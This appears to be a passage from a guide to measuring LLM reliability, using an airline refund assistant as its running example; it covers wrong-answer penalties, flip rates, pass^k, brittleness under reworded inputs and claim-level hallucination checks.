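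The objection holds in part for nearly perfect systems. At 99% accuracy, at most 1% of responses can be wrong answers, and with two such scores the flip rate can be at most 2%. The choice between accuracy and a more detailed measure therefore matters less as accuracy rises, provided the test questions resemble what customers ask.

### How large should the penalty be?

Penalties have their own drawback, because a system can avoid them by refusing to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's figures, at 1%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so when the model didn't give a correct answer, it nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer. It was not among the leaders on the net score, where GPT-6 Astra came first with 44.

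The net score handles this better because it also rewards correct answers. A model that refuses everything scores zero, which is well below the leaders but still above both OpenAI models from 2025.

The airline can correct for this by giving abstentions a cost, since each one sends a customer to its staff. If an abstention costs *c* points, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > −*c*

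which gives a threshold of (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers and no cost for abstentions, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If an abstention costs half a point, the threshold falls to 62.5%.

The right penalty and threshold depend on the use, and they can differ between questions to the same assistant. Suppose that a correct answer about a refund saves the airline $5 in staff time, while a wrong one costs $45 on average in payouts and complaints. The penalty should then be 9 times the reward, and the threshold 90%. If a correct answer about baggage also saves $5 but a wrong one costs only $5, the threshold for baggage questions is 50%.

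The choice of penalty can also change which model looks better. On the AA-Omniscience figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and lower if it is more. Someone who wants ideas to check might reasonably choose Claude Fable, while the airline would have reason to prefer Gemini for questions about refunds. OpenAI's paper says that a penalty would ideally reflect the harm done in practice, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark. It proposes stating the threshold, which at least holds every model to the same rule. A benchmark is more useful if it publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because buyers can then apply a penalty that suits their own use.

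A penalty cannot stop flips from cancelling out, because a penalised score is still an average. If a new version of the assistant starts inventing rules for ten customers and stops inventing them for ten others, its net score stays the same. To find those twenty customers, the testers have to keep both versions' results for each question and compare them.

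## Measuring brittleness with altered and repeated tests

Two versions of an assistant can have the same score but fail different customers. A tester can find the customers each version fails by changing a test item in a controlled way and comparing the results before and after the change. The comparison is informative only if the tester knows the correct answer to the changed item and can distinguish the effect of the change from random variation.

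Testing with altered inputs is older than language models. In metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, a tester who doesn't know the correct output checks a relation between outputs instead. For example, if every street is two-way, the shortest route from the station to the museum should be as long as the shortest route back. Contrast sets, which language researchers proposed in 2020, consist of test items with small edits, made by hand, that usually change the correct answer. CheckList, a method from the same year, tests language software skill by skill. Some of its tests require the output to stay the same after an edit, and others require it to change in a known direction.

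### A test in five steps

The airline first chooses test items, say 100 refund questions from old customer messages, and works out the correct answer to each from its policy. A mistake at this stage carries over to every variant of the item. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions.

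The next step is to make variants. A short program can add typos or rename a database field, but rewording takes more care. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a parser and a set of rules to determine which changes a sentence's grammar allows. For example, a sentence can go from active to passive only if it has a subject and a direct object and its main verb isn't "have". A language model then rewrote the sentences. The airline also needs some variants with a different correct answer, such as one where the ticket was bought this morning instead of last week.

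Someone then has to check that the variants keep the original meaning. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, two judge models independently compared each question with its rewording. The researchers excluded a rewording if either judge objected, and they didn't use the tested models' answers to decide what to keep. A tester who checks only the variants a system fails, and drops the doubtful ones, will make the system seem more stable than it is. The researchers also read 50 of the rewordings themselves and found no change of meaning, but even a random sample of 50 with no faults is compatible with faults in up to about 6% of all the rewordings. That matters if the test finds a flip rate of only a few per cent.

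The fourth step is to run the original and every variant several times. With 100 questions, five variants of each and five runs, the airline needs 3,000 conversations. Testing an agent also requires resetting the database before each run, because a ticket refunded on the first run would make the second run a different task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, therefore restore the original database before every attempt in their benchmark, Thinkingbox. A simulated customer can still reply differently between runs, so some of the variation that a tester attributes to the agent may come from the simulation.

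Finally, the airline compares each variant with its original. It should also run the original messages a second time to see how many outcomes flip without any change to the message. If 6% flip between identical runs and 15% flip after rewording, the rewording accounts for roughly nine percentage points.

McNemar's test, a common significance test that Kostić and colleagues used, takes the number of items a system lost, *b*, and the number it gained, *c*, and calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). It can show that accuracy has changed, but it can't detect flips that cancel out. For example, ten losses and ten gains give zero.

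### Flips, worst cases and repeated success

Some papers calculate the flip rate as the share of items that change between right and wrong, but *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts any change in the predicted label, including a change from one wrong label to another. Under one type of alteration, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their labels, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong labels. The drop in accuracy is the number of right answers lost minus the number gained, as a share of all items, so Qwen may also have gained more right answers.

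Worst-variant accuracy is the share of items that the system answers correctly in every version. Some papers instead report accuracy on the single alteration that lowers it most, which can be far higher. Suppose an assistant answers each question correctly in four of five versions, and the version it fails differs from question to question. Its accuracy may be 80% on every type of alteration, but its worst-variant accuracy is zero.

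For repeated runs of the same item, testers use success on at least one of *k* runs, written pass@*k*, and success on all *k* runs, written pass^*k*. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, traces pass@*k* to tests of code-writing models and pass^*k* to τ-bench. If every run of an item has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the other runs, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

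pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

An assistant with an 80% chance of passing an item has about a 99.97% chance of passing at least once in five runs and a 33% chance of passing all five. A clean record on a single item therefore proves little. Even an assistant that fails one time in twenty will pass all five runs 77% of the time.

These formulas apply to one item. Putting a system's average accuracy into them gives misleading results, because some items are easier than others. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing, ran each task eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single runs. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 5% of them. It actually did so on 44%, because it solved many tasks every time and some never:

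| Model | One run | At least one of eight | All eight | Some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% | 63% |

The last column is the difference between the previous two columns. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same accuracy, but Astra's successes are spread over more tasks, and it repeats fewer of them.

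### How reliably the newest agents repeat a success

Customer service agents face the same problem. The 507 tasks in Thinkingbox include order refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and requests for staff support. Code checks the final state of the database and rejects any attempt that missed a required change or made an extra one. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so an airline that watched only for crashes and error messages would have missed them.

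No model in these tests is consistent on every benchmark. On FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed every run on about half of the tasks it solved at least once, compared with about a sixth for GPT-6 Astra. The order reverses on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on software engineering. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15 of them. An airline therefore can't assume that a model that was consistent on someone else's benchmark will also be consistent on refunds.

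A steady overall score isn't evidence of consistency either. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied least from run to run, but its scores on individual tasks varied most. The overall score stayed steady because good results on some tasks offset bad results on others.

The choice of measure can change how far apart models seem. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of calls to other software, compared 19 models on 467 tasks. Success on at least one of five runs ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while success on all five ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The order of the models may change less than the gaps between them. On *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, success on all five runs was about 31 points lower than success on at least one of five, but the ranking by all five was close to the ranking by single attempts (a correlation of 0.90).

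Success on at least one run is useful to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. The airline can't do the same with refunds. For a single customer, the chance of a correct outcome is the assistant's accuracy on such questions. Success on all runs matters to the airline because many customers ask the same thing, and it indicates which questions the assistant handles properly for nearly every customer.

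### Item difficulty and sensitivity to wording

Suppose two assistants answer ten questions, each worded five ways, and both get 80% of their 50 responses right. Assistant C fails two questions in every wording, while Assistant D fails one wording of each question. The airline could send Assistant C's two questions to its staff, but it can't isolate Assistant D's failures this way.

Romanou and colleagues tell such systems apart in Brittlebench by splitting the variance of the results. Score each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of item *i*'s versions that the system answers correctly, and *ā* its overall accuracy. Then

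total variance = *ā*(1 − *ā*)

item part = average of (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²

wording part = average of *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)

and the last two add up to the first. For Assistant C, *a*ᵢ is 1 on eight questions and 0 on two, so the item part is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. For Assistant D, *a*ᵢ is 0.8 on every question, so the item part is zero and the wording part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
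|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Item part of the variance | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wording part of the variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brittleness score | 0% | 100% |

The brittleness score in the last row is the wording part divided by the total. It should be read alongside accuracy, because a very good system can have a high score. For example, an assistant might answer 100 questions in five versions each and make five mistakes, each on a different question. Its accuracy would be 99%, but its brittleness score would be 81%, because most of its small variance comes from wording. The airline would still prefer it to Assistant C, which has a score of zero but is wrong 20% of the time.

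If testers run each version only once, the variance attributed to wording also includes chance variation between runs. With several runs per version, they can separate the variance due to items, wording and repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues derive this split, but they ran each version only once and assumed that the variance from repeated runs was negligible.

That assumption is risky for agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran the same 87 tasks repeatedly with a Claude Sonnet model and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so more than a fifth of the total came from chance differences between runs. The variation between runs was concentrated in a minority of tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

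### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 alterations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they report that average performance fell by up to about 21%, compared with 12% in the March version. Citations of the figure should specify the version. A maximum is also a poor summary, because testing more models and alterations can raise it but never lower it.

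Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, showed a drop of about this size. Putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included solved examples, quotation marks lowered its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That last figure is well below what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options, so the model was probably failing to give its answer in the required form and may have known as much as before.

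The two commercial models lost less. Without any alteration, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, scored 74.0%. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
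| A persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Sentence structure reworded | −0.4 | −5.7 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces around the prompt | +1.5 | +0.8 |

GPT-5 looks more sensitive than Claude to damaged words, but the evidence is weak. For the most harmful alteration of this type, the 95% confidence intervals for the loss overlap, running from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Both models have since had several successors, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning.

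Reasoning helped Claude only slightly. When Romanou and colleagues had it reason step by step on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, its average loss fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Reasoning made a much larger difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with nonsense text. This may be because reasoning can help a model get past irrelevant text in front of a question but can't repair a damaged question.

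The default typo setting is also severe, since it gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that roughly 14% of health searches contain any typos. The airline could count the typos in its own messages and set the rate to match.

According to the abstract, a single alteration changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. That figure covers only the six open models and includes every change of order, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Some alterations barely changed the order. The average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, compared with 0.63 for new lines around the prompt.

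The brittleness score was about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones. A buyer who knows only a model's accuracy therefore can't tell whether the model resembles Assistant C or Assistant D.

### Agents that meet rewording and faults

Brittlebench tests models that answer questions, while Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA as well as the 26 τ-bench tasks. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files.

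Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In another round, tools failed with a probability of 20%, for example through a login error. A further round changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. To score rewording, the researchers divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1:

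*R* = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1)

An agent that goes from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the measure compares two averages, it misses flips that cancel out.

Over about two years of model releases, the agents' overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke the airline's rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. The latest models also handled rewording somewhat better. Consistency between runs remained low for every model. On GAIA, newer models' stated confidence was no better than older models' at distinguishing the tasks they solved from the ones they failed, and for some it was worse.

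Most agents recovered well from broken tools and changed data formats, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. They also note that they tested only some of the faults and format changes an agent encounters in use, so the good scores may partly reflect an easy test.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The measure may also contribute to this result, because an agent that fails the same task every time gets a perfect score. With only five runs, the measure also has a floor above zero. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average.

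With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score. The study also used a single set of surrounding software for each benchmark. The finding that consistency has lagged behind accuracy is based on many models and two quite different benchmarks, so it is better supported than any one agent's score.

### Synonyms, typos and missing words

Kostić and colleagues changed either the words or the sentence structure of test items, then tested 23 models on the altered versions. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language.

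In the paper's own example, the original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the altered version, the answer is "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong options include "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". The model that produced the synonyms replaced technical terms despite instructions to keep them. A psychology student could hesitate over this version too, because it also tests whether the reader can work out which theory each odd phrase stands for.

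Two other results fit this explanation. In SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the researchers left the answer's wording unchanged. The losses there were much closer together, at 3.4 points for synonyms and 2.7 for sentence structure, on a score that measures overlap with the correct words. On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more. GPT-OSS-120b fell by 9.7 points from 86.1%, while Llama 3.2 1B fell by 0.9 from 25.7%, which is about what guessing would score, so it had little to lose when a technical term disappeared.

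Model rankings on MMLU hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure. They were less stable on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases. Whether an alteration changes the order of models on a leaderboard depends partly on how many there are and how close their scores are.

Joshi and colleagues tested three models on three health tasks, using text with errors that tired or sick people might make, such as typos, deleted words and homophones (words that sound alike). In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance rose or fell by less than 5%, and they describe the models as notably robust. But in the other 119 comparisons (44%), performance fell by more than 5%, including 15 where it fell by more than half. Each comparison uses an average score, so individual answers may have flipped even where the average barely changed.

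Deleting words did the most harm. In the paper's example, a question about a drug's effect on "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" loses the disease sign and asks about the patient's "scleral and overall quality of". Failing this question doesn't make a model brittle, because nobody could be sure what it means, and the best reply might be to ask. The homophones have a different weakness, since one variant replaces "did" with "deed", a mistake few patients would make.

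### When the test itself misleads

Even careful checks miss some variants that have become different tasks. In Brittlebench, these were rare and came from changes to small but essential words, such as splitting "greater than" or dropping "of" from a statement about quantities. For the airline, a typo that turns "within 24 hours" into "within 42 hours" changes the correct answer, so the program that adds typos should leave numbers alone.

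Some tests change the content on purpose. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 science problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns. They then introduced one of 13 problems partway through, ranging from a different technical term to a false premise or a misleading suggestion. Each model worked through the clean and altered versions separately, three times each. These are the average losses in task accuracy for two models from the middle of 2026 and for all eight models in the study:

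| What the alteration affected | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, units, symbols or missing conditions | 4.3 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Premises, sources and data | 15.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 |
| Steps in the reasoning | 43.3 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| Pressure towards a conclusion | 29.4 | 28.0 | 31.5 |

Only the first row comes close to measuring brittleness, meaning failure on a reworded case, and even that row includes tasks with a missing condition. The other rows measure how easily an agent accepts bad information. That matters too, since airline customers also state false premises ("your colleague told me this was refundable"). But combining all four rows into one robustness score would mislead a buyer who wanted to know how the agent handles rewording.

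The study shows why conversations need separate tests. When an error spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, it was still there at the end 83% of the time. Altered data and premises also did little to stop the agents from moving on to the next step, so the work would have looked normal to an observer.

A variant can also be easier than the original. In Brittlebench, where GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, Llama 3.1 70B scored about two points higher on them than on the original questions, perhaps because language models handle each other's wording more easily. If so, the small losses from paraphrases understate how much accuracy models would lose on messages from people, which are less uniform. Rabanser and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, so their results on rewording may have the same problem. Testers could check this by having people reword some of the same questions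 and comparing the flip rates for the human and GPT-4o versions.

Finally, a test measures brittleness only to the changes it includes. A system that handles typos may fail when its database changes, or when the customer has already asked about three other things. Problems also occur together. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of alterations to Qwen3-8B, and some pairs lowered its accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes also mattered. Fifteen alterations make 210 ordered pairs, so testers are unlikely to run them all several times on every item.

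The airline can get better variants from old customer messages than from a list of alterations. Its staff can group messages in which customers ask the same thing and the correct answer is the same, then use one message from each group as the original and the others as its variants. These messages contain typos, missing words and stray details in the combinations that customers produce. They can't cover changes the airline hasn't made yet, such as a new booking system, so the airline would have to repeat the test after each change.

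## Checking output against a source or known facts

To catch a rule that the assistant invents every time, the airline has to compare the answers with an outside source, such as the refund policy, the booking database or an encyclopedia. Most tests of this kind check each claim separately.

### From a response to a rate

The tester, or more often a judge model, splits the response into claims that can each be true or false. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it isn't refundable" becomes "the customer's Saver ticket isn't refundable". The tester then looks for evidence on each claim and labels it supported, contradicted or not found.

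Suppose the assistant tells a customer: "Saver tickets are refundable for 48 hours after purchase. You bought yours on 3 June, so the 48 hours have passed. You can still get a refund under our medical waiver rule if you have a doctor's letter."

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Saver tickets are refundable for 48 hours | The policy gives 24 hours | Contradicted |
| The customer bought the ticket on 3 June | The booking record has the same date | Supported |
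| The refund period is over | The policy and the booking record | Supported |
| A doctor's letter makes the ticket refundable | The policy has no such rule | Not found |

Two of the four claims fail, so the rate per claim is 50%. The rate per response is 100%, because the only response contains a failed claim. If the test has nine more responses with four supported claims each, the rates become 5% per claim (2 of 40) and 10% per response (1 of 10). If the two failures were in different responses, the rate per claim would still be 5%, but the rate per response would be 20%.

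In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to help check 1,000 responses to prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. Of the 3,821 claims in those responses, 1,352 (35%) had no support in the supplied source, and 577 responses (58%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

The rate per response is closer to what the airline needs, since one invented rule can lead to a payout. But this rate rises with the length of the response. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 8% of four-claim responses and 33% of twenty-claim responses will contain an error. The airline should therefore record both rates and the average number of claims.

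### Answers about a supplied document

RAGTruth, a 2024 collection, tests whether responses stay faithful to material in the prompt. According to Agnimo and colleagues, six language models summarised texts, answered questions about passages and turned structured data into prose. Human annotators then marked every part of the responses that conflicted with the material or had no support in it.

The labels apply only to those responses, so the airline can't use them to score a new model. Someone would have to give the new model the same documents and label its answers. RAGTruth is more useful for testing a judge model, because the airline can compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels.

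Leaderboards that test models on documents need new material as models improve. The software company Vectara replaced the dataset behind its hallucination leaderboard with a larger and harder one, saying that the original had served its purpose. It said the new dataset should challenge GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. A model's hallucination rates before and after such a change aren't comparable.

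Who runs the test also matters. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's model leads the factuality benchmark Google created. The article credits Google with keeping some test items private and accepting models from other companies. These measures make favouritism harder but don't remove the conflict of interest.

A document test can't detect an error in the document, and it usually misses omissions. Suppose the policy allows Saver refunds within 24 hours only for tickets bought directly from the airline. An assistant that mentions the 24 hours but not the direct-purchase condition may not contradict the policy, yet a customer who bought through a travel agent will expect a refund. To catch this, the tester has to list in advance what a complete answer must contain.

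### Short factual questions

A short question with a single reference answer gives the tester only one claim to check. SimpleQA uses this format, and AA-Omniscience applies it to harder material, with 6,000 questions in its original version. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a spring 2026 article, reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers but also answered wrongly more often and abstained less often. It scored 20 on the benchmark's index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

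A fixed set of questions can leak into training data, so HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, generates new questions for each evaluation. In its short-answer task, PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages. An ideal model should answer every question, because Wikipedia stands in for its training data. The drawback is that two evaluations use different questions, so Bang and colleagues require scores to vary little from one generated set to the next.

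These tests measure recall, not how well a model reads a policy in its prompt, and they miss false claims around a correct answer.

### Things that do not exist

A tester can also ask about something invented, so that any substantive answer is wrong. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model describes Storyhouse, a non-existent bookshop in Hong Kong, as known for its unique collections of novels. The HalluLens task NonExistentRefusal generates such questions, and a judge model decides whether each response rejects the false premise. Agnimo and colleagues note that this task measures failure to abstain. It doesn't count the fabricated statements, so a vague sentence about Storyhouse scores the same as a page of invented history.

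The phrasing of a question can affect how often a model hallucinates. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six open models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a non-existent concept means, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. A model may deny that a concept exists when asked directly, yet define it when the question assumes it exists. An airline that asks its assistant only "Do you have a medical waiver rule?" could get a correct "no" even if the assistant would explain the non-existent rule to a customer who asked how to use it.

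Hallucination rates also varied widely by model, from 7.3% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 33.9% for Mistral and 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution. The airline should include matching questions about real tickets and count how many the assistant wrongly declines.

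Real but obscure subjects may be harder than invented ones. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark that mainly tests conversations, includes a side experiment with 350 short questions. Some concern invented artworks and research papers, while others use the same templates for little-known real ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones, possibly because an obscure paper leaves just enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, a good result on invented tickets is weak evidence of how a model will handle a real ticket type that the airline rarely sells.

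### Long answers and conversations

Long answers present a different problem, because a model can lower its rate per claim by saying very little. The HalluLens task LongWiki asks for long answers on subjects from Wikipedia and scores them with F1@*K*, which rewards both accuracy and quantity. Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall at *K*, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by a quota *K*. Then

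F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Agnimo and colleagues set *K* to 32. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 9/32, which gives a score of 0.43. An answer with 32 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.89. The second answer scores about twice as high, even though it has eight unsupported claims and the first has one. That ranking may suit an encyclopedia, but the airline would prefer the first answer.

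HalluHard tests language models in conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions, and another model playing the user asks two follow-ups. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. For every field except coding, the test takes up to five claims from each response, and a judge model searches the web, opens the cited sources (including PDFs) and checks whether they support the claims.

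Coding required a different method because a judge given a single function call out of context could fail to find the function online and label it invented, even though the response had defined it a few lines earlier. The judge therefore reads each coding response whole and looks for invented packages, installation steps and functions. HalluHard's headline figure averages the four fields, so it combines per-claim rates from three fields with a per-response rate from coding.

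On that average, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 53.8% to 38.2%. These were leading models in late 2025, and both have since had successors. The results for research questions show where search helped:

| Model | Failure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Citation doesn't match a real source | 38.6% | 7.0% |
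| Claude Opus 4.5 | Source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Citation doesn't match a real source | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% |

A claim can fail both checks. With search, most of the remaining failures were citations of real papers that didn't support the claim. A test that only checks whether citations exist, as in Naser's audit, would miss them. For the airline, the equivalent is an assistant that cites a real section of the policy for a rule that section doesn't contain.

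In law, research and medicine, the rate rose as the conversation continued. About 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions appeared again later, which suggests that the models built on their own mistakes. In coding, the rate fell, perhaps because users' follow-up questions became narrower.

The judge's instructions also affect the measured hallucination rate. For legal citations, the judge must fail a reference if any detail, such as the year, is wrong, and must fail a claim that the source only partly supports. Both rules raise the rate. If the judge can't open a page, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination, which lowers the rate.

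OpenAI published a chart in 2025 with much lower rates than HalluHard's 30%. Five of the company's models, with web browsing on, had rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three sets of prompts that call for long answers. The two tests used different models, questions and definitions of failure, and HalluHard is meant to be difficult, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's models are safer. Neither result predicts how often an assistant will misstate a short refund policy.

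### Worlds whose state is fully known

Web search can miss a source or find a wrong one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *HalluWorld* by testing models in simulated worlds whose complete state a program tracks. The benchmark applies their earlier definition of hallucination, which is based on a reference world. The program controls how much of the world it shows the model, and code grades the answers without a judge model.

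HalluWorld has three parts. The first describes rooms on a grid that contain objects, doors, fires and floods, and asks what is present or what will happen next. The second uses chess positions. The third gives the model a record of commands that an agent ran on a Linux computer, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and asks about the computer's files and processes. Some of those questions have no answer in the record, so the model should say that it can't tell. The chess figures below come from the version without any misleading text:

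| Model | Grid | Chess | Linux record | Linux questions that test abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 19.8% | 17.8% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 73.1% |

The first four models used reasoning. Kimi ran without it and with a much smaller token budget, so its figures probably overstate how far behind it is.

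GPT-5.5 rarely misread a value that was in the Linux record (0.9% of such questions), but it gave a wrong answer to almost a quarter of the questions that tested abstention. The airline could therefore get a misleadingly good result if it tested only questions that the policy answers.

Models also gave written statements too much weight. In one grid task, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 42.0% of questions when the room had an accurate notice board and on 28.4% when it had none. In chess, Liu and colleagues added a one-line description of the board that swapped two pieces. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the prompt still included the correct board. An assistant might make the same mistake if an old staff note in a booking contradicts the current record.

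Some of these errors are closer to miscalculation than to invention. GPT-5.5's error rate on chess questions was 48.3% without reasoning and 0.3% with it, so the model had all the information it needed but had to work through the position. HalluWorld counts both kinds of error because both produce false claims. A developer needs to separate them, since more reasoning may fix a miscalculation but won't supply a missing fact. On grid questions about causes and effects, however, reasoning raised Opus 4.6's error rate from 20.1% to 25.2%.

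A language model wrote the Linux questions and rated their difficulty, and the researchers kept only those rated 4 or 5 out of 5, so the questions aren't a sample of ordinary use. The answers also follow a fixed format, so the test can't catch extra claims in free text. Still, the airline can copy the method by having code check the assistant's answers against a test version of its booking database.

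### Stress tests for a particular model

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) search for prompts that make a chosen model hallucinate, whereas all the tests above use questions written or generated without regard to one model's weaknesses. They start with 500 prompts that include source material, on topics from cooking to law. The target model answers, a judge model scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 and explains the score, and an editor model rewrites the prompt to get a worse answer. From the second rewrite on, the target also sees the criticism of its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less. The procedure keeps the prompt with the highest-scoring answer.

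In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was both target and editor. The search ran once for additions that the source didn't support and once for errors in interpreting the source. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for additions and from 29 to 79 for interpretation errors. Part of the rise may come from selection, because keeping the highest of several scores would raise the average even if the rewrites had no effect.

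Some rewrites also made the task unfair, because the editor often cut source material or removed the instruction to abstain when evidence was missing. An expert checked 50 of the final prompts and found that 43 were still answerable from the source, but only 35 were both answerable and free of requests for outside information. The most convincing evidence that the search finds real faults is that 89 of the 219 prompts (41%) that passed a stricter, model-assisted check still led to unsupported claims.

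Lee and colleagues then tried 200 prompts developed for Mistral-7B on four other models. Each of the five models scored at least 80 on between 107 and 114 of the prompts, so the set looked about equally hard for all of them. But they failed on different prompts, with correlations between two models' scores of only 0.04 to 0.19. All five models scored at least 80 on just 20 prompts. A new model therefore needs a new search, as with the nonsense text in *The Illusion of Robustness*.

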